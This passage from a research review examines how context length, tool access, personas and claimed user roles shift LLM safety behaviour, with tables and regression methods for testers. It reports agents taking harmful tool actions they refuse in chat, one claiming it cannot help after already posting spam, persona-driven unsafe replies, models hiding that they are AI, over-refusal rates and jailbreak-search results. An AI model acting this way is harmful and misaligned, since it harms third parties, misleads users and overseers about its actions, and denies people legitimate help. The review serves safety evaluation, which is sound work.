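For GPT-5.5, neither the long history nor the missing reminder had an effect alone, but together they added 2.6 to the log-odds of breaking the rule. Llama broke the rule more often after a long history even with the reminder. The long histories contained only about 6,000 tokens, spread over 56 to 160 turns, and included no attacks on the agent. The failure is an unsafe action rather than compliance with a harmful request. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a related weakness in the company's models, which remembered instructions less well on long runs until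 OpenAI trained them to do better.

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, varied a single earlier turn. Nine models were given 60 questions, each asking for one negative opinion about a class of real institutions. Each question came alone, after a harmless factual question on the same topic, or after a much more extreme version of the request, which the models usually refused. Each percentage comes from 600 conversations, and a reply counts as compliant only if two judge models agreed that it was.

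| Model | Alone | After a harmless question | After the extreme request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 17.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 37.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
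| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% |

A harmless earlier question lowered compliance in every model. A refused earlier request on a related topic raised it by 36.5 points in Opus 5 and lowered it by 23.0 points in Gemini 3.1 Pro, although the two models started from similar rates. When Jordan used a refused request on an unrelated topic instead, all nine models complied less often than after the related one, with the same number of turns. A covariate that recorded only the number of turns would not capture these differences.

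The conclusions also depend on the baseline. For five of the nine models, the conclusion would change if the effect of the refused request were measured against the harmless question instead of the question alone.

These questions are only requests for opinions, and Jordan kept those that Opus 5 sometimes refused, so they are weak evidence about harmful compliance. A second experiment used public benchmark requests, mostly for usable content such as instructions or code, that six of the models sometimes refused. In that experiment, no model complied significantly more often after an earlier refusal, and Opus 5 complied 13.3 points less often. The size and direction of the effect therefore depend on both the kind of request and the model.

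### More turns and more chances

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, followed three open-weight models through conversations of up to 51 replies. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pursuing one harmful goal, and a safety classifier labeled every reply. Between 85% and 100% of first replies were safe, depending on the model and on whether the starting prompt was about medical advice or weapons. The share fell to 38–61% by the sixth reply and 15–44% by the fifty-first.

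The classifier rated the simulated user's messages as safer later in the conversation, so the decline cannot be due only to increasingly explicit requests. But the number of turns, the user's accumulated messages and the model's earlier concessions all grew together, and Salmani and Lewis do not claim to have isolated the effect of turns. Two prompts are also too few to estimate how much the decline varies among requests, even with 2,500 long conversations for each model and prompt.

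Other tests count a whole conversation as unsafe if it fails at any point. That rate can rise with length even if the model never gets worse. If h_k is the risk at turn k for a conversation that has been safe so far, the chance of at least one failure in n turns is

1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_n).

Shen and colleagues prove that if the risk of breaking a rule at the next opportunity is at least ε after every history without a violation, the chance of at least one violation in n opportunities is at least 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, even when the turns are not independent. Opportunities to break a rule may be much rarer than turns.

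Asif, Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *BLINDSPOT*, measured the rate of unsafe completion in 13 agents after 1, 4 and 8 turns and over whole conversations, which averaged 14.7 turns. GPT-4o's rate rose from 5% to 11%, 17% and 22%. A constant risk of 5% per turn would have produced 19% by the fourth turn and 34% by the eighth, so GPT-4o's risk per turn fell, perhaps because the easiest scenarios failed early. Claude Opus 4.6's rate rose from 0% to 1%, 2% and 4%, so a single-turn test would have missed all of its failures. Its increase fits a steady risk of about 0.3% per turn after the first.

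Much of the increase came from simulated users adapting to the agent's replies. When the user could not see the agent's previous reply, the rate over the whole conversation fell from 22% to 11% for GPT-4o and from 4% to 1% for Opus 4.6. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) found that raising the limit from four turns to ten increased the unsafe rate from 62.9% to 80.0% in scenarios designed to expose instability over long interactions. This comparison also does not separate the effect of more chances to fail from any real weakening of safety behavior.

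OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) warns that parts of a model's safety training may degrade in long conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that new training improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Without the starting rates, readers can't tell whether the 50% improvement was, for example, a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

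Single-turn and multi-turn safety results can also change independently. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but performed about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn conversations.

### A curve for each model

A regression can include tokens and turns as separate terms. Let ℓ be the base-2 logarithm of the total number of tokens divided by 1,000. The total should include the system prompt and tool descriptions, partly because a condition with zero padding has no logarithm. For model m,

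log( p / (1 − p) ) = a_m + b_m × ℓ + c_m × max(0, ℓ − k) + d_m × log₂(turns).

Here b_m is the change in log-odds per doubling of length, and c_m is the extra change per doubling beyond a bend at k. The equation also includes covariates for the request's position and the type of earlier text.

Leaving out the bend can produce large errors. Suppose a model refuses 5% of harmful requests up to 50,000 tokens and 40% at 200,000. A straight line in ℓ from 1,000 to 200,000 tokens predicts a refusal rate of 26% at 50,000, about five times the true rate. With a bend at 50,000, the log-odds of refusal stay flat up to that length and then rise by 1.27 per doubling. Testers need to measure several lengths on each side of the bend to locate it, because many different curves fit results from only 50,000 and 200,000 tokens.

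The effect of additional turns may instead weaken as a conversation grows. In one of Salmani and Lewis's tests, GPT-OSS-20B's unsafe replies rose from 10% at the first reply to 54% at the sixth and 72% at the fifty-first. The log-odds of an unsafe reply rose by 0.91 with each doubling of the number of replies up to the sixth, and by 0.25 per doubling after that. At the earlier rate, 95% would have been unsafe at the fifty-first reply. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, found a similar flattening, with median scores falling from about 9.5 to 6.5 to 5.5 over three turns.

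Each model needs its own coefficients because the curves can differ in direction as well as steepness. If Grok's refusal rate fell to 40%, the average for Grok and GPT-4.1-nano only went from 42.5% to 40%, so a shared slope would hide two large changes in opposite directions. The curves can also differ in shape. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) scored the quality of medical answers and found that Claude Haiku lost 25 points by the third turn, GPT-4o dropped once and leveled off, and Llama declined at every turn. But only 40 of the 238 conversations reached the sixth turn, so the later points describe a different set of conversations. Safety testers can keep the set constant by running the same prompts at every length, with random slopes to account for prompts that length affects unusually strongly.

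If tokens and turns always rise together in the data, testers can't separate their effects. They could instead run conversations of 2 and 40 turns at both 5,000 and 50,000 tokens, and repeat each combination with harmless, related and harmful earlier text. Given the results of Shen and colleagues, the analysis should also include an interaction between length and whether the user restated the rule.

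### The advertised window

A model's advertised context window is the largest input it accepts. It doesn't show how well the model works at that length or whether anyone tested its refusals there. GPT-5's window was 400,000 tokens, but Hadeliya and colleagues had to stop at 150,000 because the model could not handle 200,000 tokens of padding. Newer models may work well over much longer inputs. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that Claude Fable 5 stays focused across millions of tokens in long tasks, but that claim is about ability, not safety behavior. Rule-following can fail at much shorter lengths, as when GPT-5.5 broke its users' rules after about 6,000 tokens.

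The length limit in an operating envelope has to come from the safety tests. If a model accepts a million tokens but its developer tested refusals only up to 8,000, the tests cover less than 1% of the context window.

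## How access to tools changes safety behavior

Tools change what a model can do with a request, and they also lengthen its context. The software around the model adds a list of functions to the prompt, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. The model can then answer in prose or write a structured call, such as a call to an email function with the recipient and message filled in. The software runs the call, adds the result to the context and lets the model continue.

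An agent receives a harmful request among text that ordinary chats don't contain, and it can respond in a format with no obvious place for "I can't help with that". Refusing in chat withholds the harmful text, but an agent that has already sent an email cannot take it back by refusing afterward. *Lumen-bench* found many such refusals alongside harmful tool calls, and *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) describes a GPT-5.1 agent that submitted a spam review and then wrote that it could not help with spam.

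### Browser agents in 2024 and 2025

Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents*, wrote chat and browser versions of 100 harmful tasks. A chat version might ask for an email persuading someone to reveal their social security number, while the browser version names the person and the address. When the requests were not disguised, GPT-4o attempted 12% of the tasks as a chatbot and 74% as a browser agent. OpenAI's o1-preview rose from 4% to 13%, while Llama 3.1 fell from 23% to 10%.

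Prompt length alone did not explain the increase. When the researchers put a Wikipedia page of about 25,000 tokens before each chat request, only Gemini 1.5 complied more often. But the browser versions were also worded differently from the chat versions, and any of a browser agent's many parts could have contributed to the increase.

Chiang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?*, added parts of an agent scaffold to GPT-4o one at a time. As a chatbot, it clearly refused in all 30 runs. It clearly refused in 28 when the system prompt repeated the user's goal, in 22 when it also had to choose its actions step by step, and in 16 when it could also see web pages and its own earlier actions. The step-by-step format made no difference unless the goal was in the system prompt, so these two parts interact. The 30 runs were only 10 requests, each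 repeated three times, so the size of each drop is very uncertain.

Most of the web pages in that test were imitations. On real websites, clear refusals fell to 3 of 30, but completed harmful tasks also fell, from 10 to 1, because the agent had trouble with the more complicated pages. That difficulty would not protect against a more capable agent.

Benchmarks for agents now commonly score actions as well as words. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports that Mistral Large 2 reached a harm score of 82.2% on AgentHarm when testers made harmful requests directly. A score like that shows that an agent is dangerous, but not how much of the danger comes from its tools.

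### Eight models in five conditions

To separate the effect of tools from the effect of treating a model as an agent, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, gave AgentHarm's harmful requests to eight open-weight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The request stayed the same while the text around it changed:

- In plain chat, the model has no tools and must answer in prose.
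- Agent framing adds a system prompt that describes an autonomous assistant with real tools and urges it to use them, but the prompt lists no tools.
- With visible tools, the prompt lists seven general functions, such as sending email and deleting files, plus those that the request needs. The model must still answer in prose. The researchers ran this condition with and without the sentence urging tool use.
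- In the full tool condition, the prompt tells the model to carry out the request with the tools.

They used three wordings of each instruction and collected eight replies per wording. The table shows how often three of the models refused.

| Model | Plain chat | Agent framing | Visible tools, no urging | Visible tools, urging | Full tool condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 39.5% | 9.6% |
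| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 71.5% | 64.2% | 60.7% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 85.0% | 78.0% |

Across the eight models, agent framing changed refusal by −2.4 to +8.2 points, and most of these changes could be due to chance. Visible tools lowered refusal in every model, by 6.4 to 38.9 points without the urging sentence and by 8.5 to 54.5 points with it. The full tool condition lowered refusal by 15.5 to 84.4 points compared with plain chat.

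For Llama-3.1-70B, most of the drop came before the prompt told it to use the tools. Qwen3-32B, by contrast, fell from 96.8% to 73.0% when the tools became visible, then to 29.5% when the prompt told it to use them. In one case, it refused in chat to arrange a drug handoff, but with tools it looked for a hotel, fetched the clients' addresses and emailed them the meeting place.

Percentage points understate the change in the most cautious model, gpt-oss-20b. Its refusal rate fell by only 20.4 points, from 99.8% to 79.4%, but its log-odds of refusal fell by 4.9, almost as much as Llama-3.1-8B's (5.0). If the envelope tolerated 2% non-refusals, gpt-oss-20b would go from well inside it, at 0.2%, to about ten times the limit, at 20.6%.

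The table's chat and tool conditions were measured differently. A judge model labeled the chat replies, while a program checked the tool conditions for calls to the functions that each request needed. If a model with visible tools gave harmful help in prose, as the prompt asked, the program would miss it. A call can also be a harmless first step, such as a hotel search. Rodríguez and colleagues therefore also ran whole tasks, where refusal rates differed from the single-reply rates by 6.3 points on average, in no consistent direction. The difference was much larger for Llama-3.1-8B, which refused 7.5% of the requests in single replies and 31.6% by the end of whole tasks. Its 84-point drop is probably the least typical figure in the study.

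In plain chat, the models also refused between 23% and 61% of AgentHarm's harmless requests, not counting replies that only mentioned missing tools. Some of the drop in refusals may therefore have occurred because the models became more willing to act in general, which would reduce over-refusal too. To find out how much, testers need refusal rates for harmless requests in all five conditions.

A second experiment used requests to disclose someone's private information to an unauthorized person. Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate fell from 99.6% to 0.4% and Gemma-4-12B's from 56.4% to 48.4%. gpt-oss-20b's fell from 34.0% to 29.6%, which could be chance. The drops therefore differ widely between models outside AgentHarm too, but a model's drop on one kind of harm does not predict its drop on another very well.

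### A higher threshold for refusal

One possible explanation is that tool descriptions prevent a model from detecting harm in a prompt. Rodríguez and colleagues tested this with a harm score based on a model's activations, like the one Aziz and colleagues used for low-resource languages. They computed the harmful direction from chat prompts and used it to score tool prompts. Depending on the model, a randomly chosen harmful prompt scored higher than a harmless one 76% to 91% of the time, so the activations still contained most of the information about harm.

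The relationship between the score and refusal had changed. In a simplified version, a model refuses when

s > θ,

where s is the harm score and θ is a threshold. Rodríguez and colleagues estimated θ as the score at which a model refused half the time. It was higher with tools in all eight models. In five of them, the chat threshold was lower than the score of any harmful request in the test, so nearly everything harmful got a refusal. Any request that scored between the two thresholds got a refusal in chat and a tool call in the tool condition.

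Refusal rates differed most between chat and tool use, by 43 to 98 percentage points, for the third of requests with the lowest harm scores. The difference was smaller for the requests with the highest scores. A test set of flagrantly harmful requests will therefore underestimate how much tools change refusal of milder ones.

A higher threshold could also produce interactions with language. Suppose a request scores 5 in English and 4 in Hindi, and the threshold is 3 in chat and 4.5 with tools. The model refuses the request in English with or without tools, and in Hindi without tools, but complies in Hindi with tools. (These numbers are invented, and real thresholds are less sharp.)

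The threshold comparison assumes that a given score means the same thing in both settings. This is uncertain because the directions computed from chat prompts and tool prompts only partly coincide, with a cosine similarity between 0.22 and 0.71 (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated). Much of the signal also depended on different neurons. In the seven models without a mixture-of-experts design (one that sends each token through only part of the network), disabling the neurons that mattered most for one type of prompt damaged the harm signal on those prompts more than disabling the neurons that mattered most for the other type.

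*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) studied five open-weight models. Tool prompts weakened the activation along a similar direction in four of them, and weaker activation was associated with more unsafe calls in all five. Restoring the activation to its chat level prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly by stopping the model from calling any tool. Since some unsafe calls remained, the weakening is not the whole cause. A weaker signal and a higher threshold may both contribute, in proportions that differ between models.

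Refusals of tool requests were also easier to defeat. With the same search limit, an automated search for text that defeats refusals succeeded on 20% to 100% of tool requests and 0% to 92% of chat requests, although Rodríguez and colleagues tried only 8 to 12 requests per model. Neither study can show whether the difference began in pretraining, safety training or training to use tools.

### Chat and tool calls in the 2026 comparisons

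Gupta and colleagues also measured how often models made an unsafe tool call for harmful requests they had refused in chat. The rate was 51.9% for Qwen3-14B, 22.9% for Llama-3.1-70B and 9.8% for Command R 7B. But Command R called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. It also called a tool for only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama, so some of its apparent safety comes from calling tools less often in general. The tool versions of the prompts named particular tools and the chat versions did not, which may have widened the gap between chat and tool behavior.

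*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) compared two models with and without tools, keeping the prompts and rules the same. The models worked for a simulated bank that prohibited transferring more than $1,000 or splitting larger sums into smaller transfers. Without tools, Llama 3.1 70B never proposed breaking the rules. With a transfer function, it broke them or tried to in 12% to 85% of runs, depending on how the user framed the request. Mistral 7B also violated the policy more often with tools in most categories. It proposed violations in 18% of the text-only runs in two categories, so the abstract's claim that both models complied perfectly in text is wrong.

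Yu and colleagues counted attempted and completed violations separately. On requests that required arithmetic, Llama attempted a prohibited transfer in 82% of runs when the software blocked such transfers, and completed a prohibited transfer in 41% of runs when the software allowed them. Enforcement cannot explain this gap, because the second setting did not block violations, although Yu and colleagues cite it along with limits on execution. Separate counts are still useful because an attempt reflects the model's behavior, while a completed action also depends on what the software permits.

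*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) is the largest of these comparisons for frontier models, with 17,420 runs of six models in areas such as finance and pharmaceuticals. It measures unsafe calls but not the effect of adding tools, because it had no chat-only condition. Under a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided every forbidden call in 80% of the runs with harmful requests, and the other five models did so in 21% to 33%. GPT-5.2's rate was 31% under the neutral prompt, 73% with safety instructions, and 16% with encouragement to use tools.

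Cartagena and Teixeira argue that Claude's lead came mainly from avoiding tools. It made no tool calls in 74% of the neutral runs, and in runs with at least one call, each of the six models was safe only 11% to 24% of the time. Comparing only runs with calls is unfair to Claude because it leaves out most of the successful refusals. Making no call is usually the right response to a request that a model should refuse. Any call to a data tool also counted as forbidden in most of the test's domains, so runs with a call were unsafe almost by definition. Harmless tasks that need the same tools, such as those in *Lumen-bench*, help show whether a model is being cautious or just avoiding tools.

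Withholding a call does not guarantee safety either. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, gave seven small open models a single read-only tool that fetched a web page relevant to a harmful request. They judged the answers whether or not the model used the tool:

P(harm) = P(call) × P(harm | call) + P(no call) × P(harm | no call).

Mistral-7B called the tool for only 7.8% of harmful requests, the lowest rate of the seven models. But it gave harmful answers to 67.2% of the requests overall, including every request where it called the tool and 64.5% of those where it didn't. Llama-3.1-8B called the tool for 70.3% of the requests and gave harmful answers after 60.1% of those calls. It never gave a harmful answer without a call, so its overall rate was 42.2%. A tester who counted only tool calls would have wrongly ranked Mistral-7B as the safer of the two.

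### From small open models to frontier agents

Rodríguez and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning where they could and allowed 256 tokens per reply. Current agents usually reason before they act, which gives them a chance to notice that a request is harmful, but reasoning does not reliably prevent the harmful call. The models in *Mind the GAP* could use up to 4,096 tokens for reasoning, and five of the six still made a forbidden call in at least two thirds of the neutral runs. A keyword search of Claude's reasoning found that in 222 of 254 unsafe runs it had recognized the risk before going ahead. In a separate run, in which software blocked forbidden calls, Claude reasoned that the tools' own access controls, which a chatbot does not have, would decide whether the user had permission.

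Model size did not consistently predict how often models refused, so there is no trend to extrapolate to a frontier model. Llama-3.1-70B refused about six times as often as Llama-3.1-8B in the full tool condition, but Qwen3-32B refused less often than Qwen3-8B (29.5% against 53.7%), and Gemma-4-31B less often than Gemma-4-12B (67.3% against 78.0%).

Training could also close much of the gap. When Nawal and colleagues trained small models to refuse harmful requests in plain text, some also made fewer unsafe tool calls while still using the tool for harmless requests. Frontier developers also test agents directly, and the results can differ from those in chat. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 performed about as well overall as Sonnet 4.6 on its general safety tests, but as a coding agent it refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably and refused legitimate requests more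 often.

The drops of 15.5 to 84.4 points are therefore weak evidence about how far a current frontier agent's refusal rate would fall, or whether it would fall at all. They do give good reason not to infer an agent's refusal rate from a chat test. Seven of the eight models refused between 89% and 100% of harmful requests in chat, but with tools those seven refused between 9.6% and 79.4%.

### Tool access as a series of steps

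A single yes/no covariate for tools would miss most of the pattern here. The table converts three models' refusal rates into changes in the log-odds of not refusing, with each column adding one element to the previous condition. For visible tools, it uses the version that includes the urging sentence.

| Model | Adding agent framing | Making tools visible | Telling the model to use them |
|---|---|---|---|
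| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.5 | +3.7 | +1.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −1.5 | +3.0 | +0.1 |
| Gemma-4-12B | −0.1 | +1.0 | +0.5 |

A regression can give each of these steps its own yes/no covariate, like the earlier ones for having any tools and for having tools that act, and estimate separate coefficients for each model. The covariate for tools that act can be split into one for tools that change the user's own files and one for tools that affect other people by sending a message or moving money. Some tools don't fit into this sequence of steps. For example, a function that runs code can do almost anything the computer allows, so it needs its own covariate.

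Because visible tools affect safety behavior, a function is part of the test condition even if the operator expects nobody to use it. If a company tests an assistant with only a calendar and email and then adds a payment function, the prompt changes for every request. In the experiment, the visible tools always included the ones the harmful request needed, so an irrelevant function may have no effect. A short equivalence test could check this before the company extends its claim to the new version.

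An envelope should list the tools and their permissions. A usable entry might read "can search the calendar, and can send email to colleagues after the user approves each message", whereas "tools available" is too vague. Removing the approval step or allowing outside recipients makes it a different condition, even though the email function has the same name.

Testers should report attempted and completed harmful actions separately for each entry. Suppose an agent attempts a harmful action on 5% of harmful requests, and its permissions block 90% of those attempts. The completed rate is 0.5%, below a tolerance of 2%. If an administrator removes the restriction, the completed rate rises to 5% even though the model has not changed.

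## How persona and subject matter change safety behavior

An operator who gives a model tools usually also tells it who it is and what it is for. A hospital might assign its assistant a persona, a cheerful character named Nora, and set its purpose as answering questions about the hospital. A user might then claim a role by beginning with "I'm a nurse on this ward". The persona, purpose and role all reach the model as text and can change how often it refuses, but they don't justify the same changes.

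An assigned persona should rarely make a model more willing to help with harm, since a cheerful manner doesn't make a dangerous answer safer. A narrow purpose should make the model refuse more requests. For example, a hospital assistant is right to decline to prepare a visitor's tax return, but a general chatbot that declined would be over-refusing.

Claimed roles are hard to handle because anyone can type "I'm a nurse". A clinician who asks about the usual dose of an antipsychotic needs the number, while a patient may be better served by a referral to the prescriber. The model should give a claimed role more weight if the hospital's login confirms it, and no weight if the answer would do serious harm no matter who received it.

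A refusal rate alone doesn't show whether a change in behavior is justified or a fault. Suppose the hospital's policy is to answer dose questions from staff and refer patients to a pharmacist, and the assistant declines 4% of dose questions from staff and 90% from patients. Most of that 86-point gap is what the hospital wanted. The assistant departs from the policy on 4% of staff questions and 10% of patient questions, and the regression should predict these departures rather than refusals. Answers to harmless off-topic questions need their own label, because they are neither harmful compliance nor over-refusal.

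### Personas assigned to the model

For *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote 25 personality profiles of about 50 words each. They put these in the system prompts of four open models and tested about 380 prompts in eight areas, such as violence and privacy. Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe replies 3.3% of the time without a persona and 17.3% on average with one. The other three models, one from the Gemma 3 family and two from Qwen3.5, averaged between 25% and 32% with a persona. With a persona low in conscientiousness, the models gave unsafe replies 35% to 47% of the time, depending on the model. With one high in both conscientiousness and agreeableness, Llama's rate was 3.8%, close to its baseline.

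The most dangerous personas were similar across models, with rank correlations between 0.71 and 0.96. Testers can therefore use one model's worst personas to choose test conditions for the next, although the rates don't transfer. Sample dialogues are also part of the test condition, because adding five harmless ones in the persona's voice cut the average rate from 31.6% to 2.8% for Gemma-3-27B, but only from 28.9% to 23.0% for Qwen3.5-27B.

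The profiles were deliberately extreme, and few businesses want an assistant with a psychopathic persona. Milder personas seem to matter less. In *The Shadow Self* (2026), which gave agents personas without any harmful intent, a risk-tolerant persona raised one measure of misaligned behavior by 8.75 points compared with a risk-averse one. But the effect can be large in commercial models. *PersonaHate* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini refused 96.2% of direct requests for hateful text but only 29.5% of requests that included a persona, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's refusal rate fell from 100% to 79.9%. Refusals were counted using a list of phrases, so the exact rates are uncertain. These are not the newest models, and a current one would need its own test.

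A persona can also raise refusal. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), a "Safety Monitor" persona increased refusal of jailbreak prompts from 53.2% to 70.9%. Before adopting it, an operator would need to know how the persona affects responses to harmless requests.

Giving a model any persona might change how often it refuses, regardless of the persona's details. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found that both personas it tested sharply reduced refusal. It had no control that gave the model only a name, and it suggests adding one. Testers could compare "You are Nora" with "You are Nora, a cheerful ward guide".

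Personas can cause faults that refusal rates don't measure. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025), 16 models playing a neurosurgeon disclosed that they were AI only 22.7% of the time. Instructing them to answer honestly about their nature raised this to 66.6% without removing the role, while a general instruction to prioritize honesty raised it only to 26.2%.

### What users say about themselves

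In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) gave 41 models 19 mental health cases in three voices: a clinician describing a patient, a caregiver describing a loved one, and a person describing themselves. The models recommended consulting a professional in 66% of replies to clinicians and 95% of replies to caregivers and patients. When the models mentioned either of two antipsychotics for obsessive-compulsive disorder, they included a dose in 80 of 211 replies to clinicians and 4 of 82 replies to caregivers and patients.

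That looks like reasonable tact. It is harder to defend how the models handled lisdexamfetamine, the only drug with US approval for binge-eating disorder. When asked an open question about what they would recommend, they named it in 92% of replies to clinicians but only 18% of replies to patients. When patients asked directly about medication, the models named it 79% of the time. Twenty models never volunteered it to patients, yet rated it about as suitable for them as for the clinicians' cases (2.2 and 2.0 on a scale from −3 to 3). A hospital might want models to bring up stimulants only with prescribers, but then it should write that policy down and test for it.

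Flathers and colleagues take no position on whether the answers should differ. They point out that deliberately tailoring answers requires either a gated tool that identifies the user or guessing who the user is from their writing, which is easy to manipulate and may be unfair.

Their comparison also varies more than the speaker's role. The clinician's version named the diagnosis in all 17 cases that involved a disorder, while the patient's named it in seven and had misspellings. *CompAIssionate Other* (2026) controls for such differences better by adding one sentence about the user's identity to an otherwise unchanged post. It includes "student" and "teacher" conditions to separate the effect of a particular identity from the effect of disclosing any identity.

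Claiming a role can also increase refusals. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,390 prompts from students who were defending live networks in a sanctioned contest, so every refusal was an over-refusal. Three models from 2024 refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned authorization, such as "I'm on the blue team", and 11.6% of the rest. The gap may partly reflect students mentioning authorization mainly when a task sounded alarming. When the researchers reworded refused prompts to leave out the authorization, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%, though some of that drop may be due to chance, since a model that refuses once may comply on a second try.

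Prompts with both a claim of authorization and a security term such as "exploit" had the highest refusal rate in the study, 50.0%, compared with 28.7% for prompts with a security term alone. Judging from the published rates, only about ten prompts had both. The claim raised the log-odds of refusal by 0.9 among prompts with security terms and by 0.75 overall, so there is little sign that security terms change the claim's effect.

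*Food Noise & False Safety* (2026) tested questions about eating disorders and found that claiming clinical authority or asking on behalf of a friend made some models more accommodating and others more restrictive. Stored information about a user can act like a claimed role. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026), adding a user profile or character traits to an agent's memory increased the success of harmful requests by about 7%.

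Other disclosures may not affect refusal. *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* (2026) found no refusals in 450 replies to prompts with and without a stated sexual orientation, though the prompts covered only 50 questions. Some replies contained unsupported assumptions about gay users.

### Asking how somebody else would answer

A prompt can also mention a persona without assigning it to the model or the user. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) asked models, for example, whether a Black person would classify a text as offensive. The study tested 15 personas defined by gender, race, religion or disability on 16 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The three tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating politeness and rating offensiveness. The personas and nine prompt wordings made 135 combinations, so the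 researchers drew ten at random for each text. Each model still received about 127,000 prompts.

All the tasks were harmless, so the researchers counted every refusal as false. The rate averaged 1.4% for the logic task, 5.6% for politeness and 14.7% for offensiveness. To divide the refusals among the four factors, they used a measure of how far the outcomes shift when one factor's value is known. For a yes/no outcome it reduces to

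importance of a factor = average of |p_value − p| / [2p(1 − p)],

where p is the overall refusal rate and p_value is the rate at one value of the factor. A factor that completely determined refusal would score 1. From the published rates, the average shift in the numerator is about 10 percentage points for the model and 5 for the task. Persona came third and wording last.

The researchers' logistic regression does not clearly support ranking wording as the least important factor. Replacing "atheist", the reference persona, with "Black" added 2.62 to the log-odds of refusal, and "White" added 2.18. But seven of the eight wording coefficients were between −1.5 and −2.0, larger in size than the other 12 persona coefficients. The two methods can give different results because the coefficients compare each wording with the first one, while the importance measure compares it with the average, and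 those seven wordings have similar effects.

The regression also had no interaction terms, although the data suggest that it needed them. It used a single coefficient for each persona, which can't capture differences between models. Four Llama models refused 48% of the time on average when the persona was Black, while Qwen1.5-32B refused most often for transgender and non-binary personas.

Some of these refusals may not be faults. A model that declines to guess how a Black person would rate a text may be avoiding a stereotype, which a developer could reasonably want. Others may not be refusals at all. The phrase list counted any reply that began with "No," as a refusal, but that is also a natural way to answer "Would a Muslim person classify this text as…?", and nobody checked the labels by hand. Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 models almost never refused, so the study is weak evidence of what current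 models would do.

### Seven subject areas

In *Unpredictable Safety*, Bugaud (2026) wrote 20 scenarios in each of seven subject areas. Each scenario had one version that asked for an analysis of a harm and one that asked for help committing it. Five open models with 12 to 70 billion parameters answered every version three times, for 4,200 interactions. A judge model scored the harmful guidance in each response from 1 to 5, and Bugaud counted a score of 3 or more as compliance. The table covers the requests for help.

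| Subject | Score of 3 or more (95% interval) | Score of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Human trafficking | 14.7% (10.0–20.0) | 1.7% |
| Corruption | 21.7% (15.0–28.7) | 3.3% |
| Environmental crime | 24.7% (17.7–32.0) | 0.7% |
| Elections | 25.0% (18.3–32.0) | 9.3% |
| Labor | 49.7% (41.0–58.3) | 5.7% |
| Scientific fraud | 69.7% (61.7–77.3) | 21.7% |
| Surveillance design | 85.7% (79.7–91.3) | 56.7% |

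The stricter cutoff shrinks the gap between trafficking and surveillance from 71 points to 55, and moves labor in among the four lowest subjects.

The intervals are too narrow for a claim about new scenarios, because they treat five models' results on the same scenario as independent. A rough calculation from the published variances suggests they should be about one and a half times as wide. Even at that width, the intervals for trafficking and surveillance would be far apart, so luck in drawing the 20 scenarios can't explain the gap.

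The way Bugaud wrote the requests might explain much of the difference in compliance between subjects. Within labor, compliance ranged from 0% for exploiting migrants to 84.4% for monitoring workers, so a different mix of scenarios could have produced a very different average. In 81% of the requests for help, the user claimed a role such as official or manager. The surveillance and fraud requests often also described an engineering task, while requests in the four subjects with the lowest compliance named the crime in plain legal terms. The measured effect of subject therefore includes the effects of the claimed role and the wording. Bugaud proposes removing or swapping the roles to measure how much they contribute.

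People also disagree about what a model should refuse. Bugaud chose the subjects partly for their legal status in the United States. The four subjects with the lowest compliance have dedicated criminal statutes and enforcement agencies, while surveillance and scientific fraud do not. If a developer's policy allows help with lawful workplace monitoring, many of the surveillance replies follow it and are not failures. In 79% of the pairings of a model with a surveillance scenario, the model gave guidance when asked for help even though it identified the harm when asked for an analysis. Simple ignorance of the harm therefore doesn't explain these replies, but this doesn't settle whether the model should have refused.

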